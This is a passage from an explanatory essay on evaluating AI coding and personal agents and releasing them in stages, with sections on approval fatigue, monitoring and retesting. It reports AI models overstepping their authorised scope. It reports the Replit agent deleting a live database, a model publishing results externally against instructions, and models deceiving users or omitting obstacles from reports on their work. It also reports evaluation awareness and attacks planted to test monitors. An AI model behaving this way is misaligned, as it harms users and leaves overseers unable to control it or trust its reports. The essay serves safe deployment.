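That may be right, but experienced users could also be interrupting more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%), so most interruptions don't seem to be last-minute rescues. The interruption rate is therefore a poor substitute for a failure rate.

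### Why trust is not evidence of reliability

An agent's record gives its user some information. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These users gave the agent more freedom as it improved, although Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

Trust can also grow without any improvement in the agent. Claude Code originally asked for approval of every action by default, so some users may have taken a while to change the setting. People who had a bad experience may have given up before their 750th session, which would leave mostly satisfied users in the experienced group. Anthropic also found that the longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests something besides the models' ability drove the change.

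After 750 sessions without a failure, a user can rule out only failure rates above about 0.4%, and only for the kind of work those sessions involved. The record also leaves out any failures the user didn't notice.

In August 2026, Anthropic published more direct evidence about human supervision in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Users approved 97% of requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with those requests switched off. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command that would never run.

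Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 earlier requests. *Auto mode*, in which a second AI system reviews each action and blocks risky ones, stopped 89% of the same commands.

If an agent attempts a dangerous command in ten sessions out of 1,000, reviewers like these would let through eight or nine of the commands, while auto mode would let through about one. A company that relies on human approval to make an agent safe could therefore be getting very little protection.

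The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have paid less attention. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of approving requests but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode protects against instructions hidden in outside content. He would rather find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

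An operator can run a similar experiment on its own reviewers by occasionally showing them a fake request that they should refuse and that runs nothing if approved. This tests how well the check works, as planting faults does for a model judge. Asking people for fewer, larger decisions may also help. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests, although many of the rejected plans were presumably contrary to users' preferences rather than dangerous.

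### What different operators can find out

Model developers have the most evidence because they can test a model before anyone else has it, read its written reasoning and study how their own staff use it. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also lists tests of whether Astra respects warnings and reports honestly on its coding work, and evaluations by two outside organisations, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

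Developers know much less about what their customers build. Anthropic can't reliably tell which API requests belong to the same session, whether a person reviews the result, or whether a financial trade Claude orders is real or part of a test. It estimated that only 0.8% of actions on the API were irreversible, but this estimate relied on Claude's judgements of individual tool calls. The low average also doesn't reduce the risk to a customer whose agent does take irreversible actions.

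A company deploying an agent can see most of what the developer can't. It has its own logs, past examples of the work and employees who know what a good result looks like. It can test the model with its own harness and permissions, and run A/B tests if it has enough users. But it usually can't inspect how the model was trained, and it has to rely on the developer's account of tests it can't repeat.

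Someone running a personal agent can judge it by published scores, other people's reports and their own experience. They are unlikely to have enough sessions to measure a rare failure, and usually nobody else checks their judgement. As Yue found, weeks of good behaviour in a small inbox may not carry over to a large one. A few property checks on a copy of the real data could reveal a serious fault, but for most individuals, restricting the agent's permissions is more practical than estimating how often it will fail.

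Individuals may also have less control over when the agent changes. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and small-team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. Large companies had to switch it on themselves, at least at first, which gave their administrators time to review it. Users who had judged Claude Code by how it behaved when it asked for approval, and who were moved to auto mode, were using a different harness from the one they had judged.

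### The model OpenAI held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint. An operator judging by capability alone would have expected an upgrade.

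But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. According to Reuters' summary of the interview, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, one was "scope authorization". The model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. The other was deception, which included failing to disclose accurately what it had and hadn't done.

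OpenAI later gave the same reasons. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

Staying within scope is a property, and OpenAI appears to have required it for release, so better performance elsewhere couldn't make up for the failures.

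Jain also described a trade-off. A model that stops at every obstacle is less useful, and GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness". Persistence could plausibly lead a model to finish a hard task in one session and exceed its authority in another. An operator who rewards an agent only for finishing its work should therefore check whether it has also become more likely to overstep.

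OpenAI does not appear to have published the failure rates, the number of cases or the standard the model missed. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the report didn't identify the two evaluations on which the model did worse. So outsiders can't judge how often the model failed, or whether another company would have released it. The decision followed months of publicity about OpenAI's agents breaking into other organisations' systems, which may have made OpenAI more cautious.

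OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to extracts from its system card in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI is investigating why.

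A decline in honest reporting was one reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but getting worse at something doesn't automatically stop a release. The omissions may be less serious or less common than the earlier model's deception, but nobody outside the company can check this without figures for GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, so its good results are somewhat weaker evidence.

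### Test suites or live feedback

OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra's faults in internal testing, before the public could use it. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed relied on users and live comparisons instead. People who build agents disagree about which is the better way to judge readiness.

The case for live feedback is that real users bring the right mix of situations, so nobody has to guess it. They also react to things a test suite may leave out, such as whether a correct suggestion came at a bad moment. A test set that takes months to build may be out of date when it is finished. Offline scores also don't always predict performance in use. For code review tools, the correlation between offline and online F1 scores was near zero. Anthropic argues that much of what it learned about supervision couldn't have come from pre-release tests alone.

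Those who prefer formal test suites, including Anthropic in its advice on evaluating agents, can reply that live feedback reveals a failure only after it has affected someone. A suite can also test every version in the same rare and dangerous situations, which users may not encounter for months.

User feedback is also less reliable when an agent misreports its work. If the agent falsely says it tested a change, the user has little reason to complain until the change breaks something. Satisfaction could therefore rise because the agent has become better at making unfinished work sound finished. Testing for honest reporting before release is especially important because operators are unlikely to detect the problem from users' ratings.

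How well a live comparison works depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose users reject the agent's work in 5% of sessions, and a new version reduces this to 4%. An A/B test needs about 6,700 sessions with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction, at the usual 5% significance level. A popular product could collect them in a day, and most of the rejected work would do little harm.

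If the new version doubled the rate of wrong payments, from one in 10,000 sessions to two, detecting the increase would take about 235,000 sessions with each version, and users would suffer about 70 wrong payments during that time. A suite with a few hundred cases couldn't measure such small rates either, but it could include the situations in which a wrong payment is most likely, such as when two suppliers have similar names.

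Anthropic used both kinds of evidence to support auto mode. Apollo Research planted artificial attacks in records of real coding work, and Anthropic strengthened auto mode against the ones that succeeded. Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version caught. A fixed set of cases can show both effects of a change, but users' complaints would probably reveal only some of the remaining misses.

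Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the artificial attacks, these sessions show harm in actual use. However, Anthropic doesn't say it assigned the modes at random, so people may have used auto mode for different work.

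Relying mainly on live feedback is defensible when users quickly notice mistakes and can easily undo them, as with code suggestions, draft replies and bug reports that an engineer will read anyway. It is also a sensible start when nobody yet knows what people will ask for, provided the agent's permissions are narrow enough that early mistakes do little harm.

Formal tests before release are much easier to justify when an agent can make payments, permanently delete data, message outsiders or change security settings, or when its mistakes take a long time to appear. The insurance agent can't change a patient's treatment directly, but if it prepares a request badly, the patient may wait weeks for approval before feedback reveals the mistake.

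Coding agents whose patches go through review fall between these cases. A team can run a small suite to check that a new version stays within its permissions and hasn't brought back old faults, then run a live comparison to see whether programmers prefer its work. If nobody reads the patches carefully before merging them, the programmers' preferences are a much weaker reason to trust the new version.

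## Releasing an agent in stages

A *staged release* lets an operator learn from real use as well as from testing before release. The agent starts with very little access and gets more in steps, each of which depends on evidence from the step before. This limits the harm that a fault missed by the tests can do before somebody notices it.

Several recent papers put the stages of release in much the same order. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that help run online services, recommends starting with replays of past incidents. The agent then investigates live incidents without being able to change anything, acts under supervision, and finally acts alone within limits. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar sequence, as does *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), which is about agents that analyse satellite images after disasters. *Trust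 Before Autonomy* adds that nobody has published a replay or live trial of such an agent. Engineers evidently find this order sensible, but their agreement isn't evidence that it works better than another.

For a coding or personal agent, the procedure could look like this:

| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Who decides | What triggers a pause or a step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the use and the tolerable failures | A written list of allowed actions, acceptable failure rates and failures that end the release | The operator, with the people whose data or systems the agent will touch | Disagreement about what counts as a failure |
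| Check properties | No violation of a critical rule, from checks that catch planted faults | The operator, advised by someone who didn't build the agent | Any violation of a critical rule |
| Run on real inputs without the power to act | Proposals that match what people did, or differ for good reasons | The people who do the work now | An attempt at an action outside the list |
| Allow reversible actions with approval | Enough proposals that needed no correction, and proof that a refusal blocks the action | The operator | A failed undo, or more corrections than agreed |
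| Allow limited unattended action | A failure rate within the tolerance, on a limited volume of work | The operator, with someone on duty who can stop the agent | One severe violation, or several serious ones close together |
| Widen one class of action at a time | A separate record for each new class | The operator | A worse record, which sends that class back a stage |

### From written limits to shadow mode

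Stating what the agent will be used for includes deciding what counts as success. Jarmak points out that a command to restart a service can finish without an error even though the service never recovers. Similarly, a merged patch isn't a success if someone has to revert it right away. Huo and colleagues advise sorting the agent's decisions in advance into those a person must review beforehand, those a person can review afterwards and those that need no review. They also note that there is no accepted standard for how much testing is enough, so the operator has to set one.

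The operator, not the agent's developer, is responsible for these choices. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix* (2026), GitHub's Marcelo Oliveira says GitHub is accountable for the quality of the fixes its agent suggests, while customers decide what to merge.

Once the agent has passed its property checks, it can run in *shadow mode*, where it receives real requests and records what it would do, while a person does the work. A mail agent might list the messages it would delete, and the operator could compare the list with what the owner deleted. The harness has to block the agent from deleting messages, because an instruction not to delete could be lost in compaction.

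Shadow mode can't show how an agent handles the results of its own actions, so it gives weaker evidence about long tasks. An agent in shadow mode also still reads private data.

### From approval to unattended action

Next, the agent can take reversible actions after a person approves each one. An action is reversible only if its effects outside the agent can be undone. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that restoring an agent's earlier configuration doesn't undo actions it has already taken elsewhere, such as sending an email.

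A high approval rate is weak evidence that the agent is ready to work alone. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a dangerous command. Reviewers can also hide an agent's mistakes by correcting them. In Jarmak's example, a reviewer approves every database query, but only after fixing its date range or target. The agent would repeat these mistakes if it worked alone, so Jarmak recommends recording what reviewers change as well as what they approve.

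The operator also has to check that a refusal stops the action. Jarmak built an approval queue for her own agents and later found scripts that kept running when a required component was missing. An operator can look for such gaps in a test copy by refusing an action, then retrying it with each component removed in turn.

In limited unattended use, the agent works alone until a trigger makes it stop and ask. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as common triggers. Low confidence is the least reliable of these, because an agent that has failed may be as confident as one that has succeeded.

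Meta has used limits of this kind on a large scale. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR that reviews low-risk code changes and merges those that pass, without a human reviewer. Some of the changes come from an AI agent that works from "runbooks", prepared instructions for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. Each runbook has to qualify separately:

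- Over the past 60 days, its changes must have caused no production incidents, people must have rejected or reversed few of them, and Meta must have merged a minimum number.
- A daily cap limits how many of its changes RADAR can merge. Runbooks with a good record can get a higher cap, up to 2,000 a day.
- A model scores every change for risk. By default, only changes among the least risky 20% qualify, but for runbooks with a strong record the limit is 50%.
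- Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive code.

RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes, including some made by people and by conventional programs. The changes it merges cause production incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes. RADAR handles only changes already judged low-risk, so this comparison doesn't show that it reviews code better than people do. The cap still matters when incidents are rare, because at 2,000 changes a day, a runbook that causes one incident per 10,000 changes would cause one every five days.

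### Widening one class of action at a time

Meta's separate rules for each runbook resemble what Jarmak recommends for agents in general. She keeps a separate record for each class of action and widens the agent's authority in one class without changing the others. She argues that hundreds of clean service restarts don't show that an agent can safely replace the passwords and keys that services use to reach each other. Restarting again can often fix a bad restart, but a mistake with the keys could lock out the people who need to fix it.

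*Soei* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for coding agents, with five levels from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. An agent qualifies for a level separately in each class of task.

Jarmak marks how well the evidence supports each piece of her advice, and much of the support is thin:

| Advice | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| Widen authority once people approve about 95% of proposals unchanged | One practitioner's article, with no measurements |
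| Widen authority one class at a time | The same article, plus a controlled study of how well people understand an agent's behaviour |
| Test whether a human approval step can really stop an action | A proposed framework and a review of government policies, neither of which tested such steps |
| Hold people responsible only for what they can control | A conceptual paper and interviews with users of partly automated cars |

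The 95% threshold is the easiest to misuse. If a reviewer approves 19 out of 20 proposals unchanged, the observed rate is 95%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. Even a true rate of 95% means that one proposal in 20 needs a correction or a refusal, which may be far too many for an agent that will work alone. Keeping separate records for each class is easier to defend without direct evidence, because the agent has no record in a class where it has never acted.

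### A worked decision about dependency updates

Suppose a company wants a coding agent to merge dependency updates unattended. A *dependency* is an outside package that a program uses, and an update replaces it with a newer version. The job is frequent, fairly uniform and usually easy to undo. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests most often for changes to documentation, automated checks and how software is built, and least often for bug fixes and performance improvements. Changes to how software is built are closely related to dependency updates.

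One reason for caution is that roughly one dependency update in eight brings a breaking change, according to GitLab (2026). The company sells an agent that fixes these breakages, but the agent never merges anything on its own.

**Use and tolerance.** The company allows the agent to change the version numbers of packages the program already uses. An update that needs any other change goes to a programmer. A serious violation is choosing a version with a publicly known security flaw, editing a forbidden file or proposing an update that would break the live service. The company will tolerate one serious violation per 100 updates, or about ten a year at 20 updates a week. It should first ask whether it could accept that many.

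**Property checks.** Ordinary tests won't reveal a known security flaw if the program still works. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined the packages that pull requests on GitHub added or updated. Agents chose a version with a known flaw 2.46% of the time and people 1.64% of the time, although the two groups may have been doing different work. A patched version was available in about 87% of the cases where agents chose a flawed one.

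An agent that chose a version with a known flaw in 2.46% of its changes would have less than a 0.1% chance of getting through 300 changes without choosing one. Rather than wait for that to happen, the company should have a program check each proposed version against a public list of known flaws and block the merge if the version is listed, whatever the agent decides.

In **shadow mode**, which lasts a few weeks, the agent prepares each real update in a spare copy while programmers do the job themselves. The company can also replay last year's updates, using the list of flaws as it stood on each date. These results don't count towards the final total, because nobody runs the agent's version on the live service.

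In the next stage, approval, the agent opens pull requests and programmers decide whether to merge them. A violation counts even if a programmer catches it, because no programmer will be there to catch similar ones later. A change counts as clean only after, say, 30 days without trouble.

By the 3/n rule, the company needs about 300 changes without a violation to be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 1%. If one violation occurs, it needs about 475 changes in total. At 20 changes a week, that takes 15 weeks with no violations or 24 weeks with one. The changes also have to be reasonably independent. Updating the same package in 40 programs on one day is closer to one case than to 40.

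The company should choose between these two plans before it starts. If it aims for 300 clean changes and switches to 475 after seeing a violation, an agent with a true violation rate of exactly 1% gets a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from about 5% to 7.5%. If the company changes the agent in response to the violation, it has to restart the count.

**Limited unattended action.** Suppose the company chose 475 changes in advance and found one violation, an update that would have stopped invoices from printing. Because that meets the tolerance, the manager responsible for the service lets the agent merge up to five updates a day, during working hours and after all the tests pass. Updates to packages that handle payments or logins still need approval.

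Any engineer on duty can pause the agent without asking. It also pauses automatically after two serious violations in a batch of 50 changes. An agent with a serious violation rate of 1% per change would trigger this pause in about 9% of batches, rising to about 72% if the violation rate rose to 5%.

### Why the record doesn't extend to database migrations

A *database migration* changes how a program's stored data is organised, for example by splitting a column of full names into first names and surnames. None of the 475 changes was a migration, so the agent's failure rate on migrations is still unknown.

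An agent's success with updates is weak evidence that it can handle migrations, because migrations fail in different ways. A bad update usually makes a test fail or a program crash, and restoring the old version fixes it. A migration can finish without an error and still discard data, which restoring the old code won't bring back. A backup might recover that data, but it won't contain any records customers have added since it was made.

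The two kinds of work can also overlap, since a new version of a database package may require a migration. The harness should detect such updates and send them to a programmer. If the company wants the agent to handle migrations too, it has to begin again by deciding which failures it could tolerate. Jarmak would always require human approval for actions that are irreversible or could do widespread damage, however good the agent's record.

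### When one violation is enough

The tolerance of one in 100 applied to violations such as the invoice fault. If the single violation among the 475 changes had instead been an agent bypassing the merge controls and deleting customer records, the company should stop the release, even though the count would be the same.

The harm from a single violation might be enough to justify stopping the release. The violation would also prove that a control the company relied on doesn't work, no matter how many other changes were clean. And the company couldn't realistically run enough changes to show that such violations are rare enough. The release should resume only after someone has found how the agent got past the control, fixed the problem and tested the fix.

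@IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, a Japanese trade article, describes one such failure by an agent from the software company Replit. The agent wiped a live database and destroyed more than 1,200 records, even though the user had told it 11 times not to change anything.

### How OpenAI restored access to a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, concerns a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The company gave a limited group of its own staff access and monitored what the model did, but had to step back from this limited release.

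The model did things that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it published its results outside the company despite instructions to share them only internally. In other cases, each step looked acceptable, but together they led to something nobody would have approved.

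OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory, because checking one action at a time had not been enough. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed low severity. It then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

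This is a good example of the procedure because limited access gave OpenAI the chance to find the faults before a wider release. It is much weaker evidence that the repairs worked. The account is OpenAI's own and includes almost no rates. OpenAI doesn't report how many sessions there were, how many went wrong, what share of unwanted actions the monitor caught or how often it raised a false alarm. The replay also used situations in which OpenAI already knew the model had misbehaved, so it doesn't show how well the monitor would detect misbehaviour in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier actions in the replay.

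The severity ratings are open to question too. One action that OpenAI rated low-severity would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out. An operator deciding whether to widen access should rate such an action by what it could have done, since the command might succeed next time.

### What monitoring has to record

Operators need records of the agent's work to find out whether their tests predict its behaviour. Incident reports alone aren't enough, because six violations could come from 100 changes or from 10,000.

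*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends recording the exact old and new versions, the start and end of the trial, how much work the agent did, any alerts, and the reason for any rollback. Gupta would add the versions of the instructions, tools and rules. Jarmak would include proposals that people rejected or that timed out, because leaving them out makes the agent look better. The operator should also record the kind of situation, using the same categories as in the tests, so that a change in the mix of work isn't mistaken for a change in the agent.

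Suppose the company forecasts from its tests that the agent will commit one serious violation per 200 updates. It should then expect about two in 400 unattended updates. If it finds six, the forecast was probably too low, since six or more would occur less than 2% of the time if the forecast were right.

Those six are only the violations somebody noticed. To estimate the rest, a programmer could check a random 100 of the other 394 updates. Finding one more violation there would suggest about four in the whole 394, for a total of ten. Without a random sample, a company can't tell whether a low count means that the agent is reliable or that violations are being missed.

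Huo and colleagues suggest setting automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps, and linking each user's complaint to the trajectory behind it. A person or program also has to act on the alerts. In September 2026, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI's monitoring detected an agent's forbidden contact with an outside service about 15 minutes after it happened. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued until about two and a half hours had passed. For serious violations, it is safer for the alert to pause the agent automatically and for a person to decide whether to restart it.

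### Changes that call for new tests

An agent's good record applies only to the version that produced it and the conditions it worked under. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* recommends withdrawing an agent's wider authority when those conditions change materially. *Soei* would withdraw it automatically if replayed tests or live results got worse, for example after a model upgrade.

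| What changes | Why earlier evidence may not apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new model can fail on different cases | The whole suite, then shadow mode |
| Harness | A new way of summarising could drop the user's rules | Property checks, including long sessions, and tests of every block |
| Tools | A tool may act differently or return its results in another form | Cases that use the tool, and a test of the undo |
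| Permissions | The same mistake can do more harm | Every stage, for the new class of action |
| Users | New people bring new requests, and perhaps attackers | A new operational profile, cases for the new situations, then shadow mode |

If some cases fail after a change, the operator shouldn't simply accept the new behaviour as the expected result. Gupta warns that accepting it automatically makes faults indistinguishable from approved changes.

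Retesting can take longer than a model version stays in use. The company in the example needs 24 weeks to examine 475 updates, so it will never finish if its supplier replaces the model every three months. It could keep the old model until the new one is ready, if the supplier allows that. It could also replay the last 475 updates with the new model in a few days, then let the new model merge one update a day instead of five while evidence from live use builds up. Blocks in the harness are especially useful here because a program that rejects software versions with known flaws works the same way whichever model proposes them.

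A user who can't refuse an update to a personal agent can still withdraw the agent's permission to send and delete mail until the new version has passed a few checks.

### Is a staged release an experiment on users?

Staged release relies on finding some faults in real use, so those faults may harm people. An operator who expects unknown faults and releases the agent anyway is, in a sense, experimenting on those people. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. That explains why developers learn from deployment, but whether they may impose the risk on others is a separate question.

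Releasing an agent to a small group first is usually better than releasing it to everyone at once, because fewer people are exposed to its faults and the operator has a chance to find them before wider release. But limiting access doesn't always keep the effects within the group. When OpenAI's model published its results, outsiders used them in their own work before the company could withdraw them.

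The harm also matters less if the operator can undo it. Archiving the wrong email is a tolerable way to discover a fault if the owner can restore it, but sending a medical record to a stranger isn't. This is why the procedure allows reversible actions first, and why some actions should always need approval.

Consent is the most difficult condition to meet. Users can agree to try an unfinished agent if the operator tells them what it can do and what has gone wrong so far, and lets them leave without losing anything. But employees may find it hard to refuse their employer, and the people who receive an agent's emails, or whose records are in the database it works on, have usually not given consent.

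The case for learning from deployment is strong when the people at risk are few and willing, and the operator can undo any harm. If a failed action could permanently harm someone who never agreed to take part, the operator should allow that action only in simulation or with human approval, even if this means learning more slowly.
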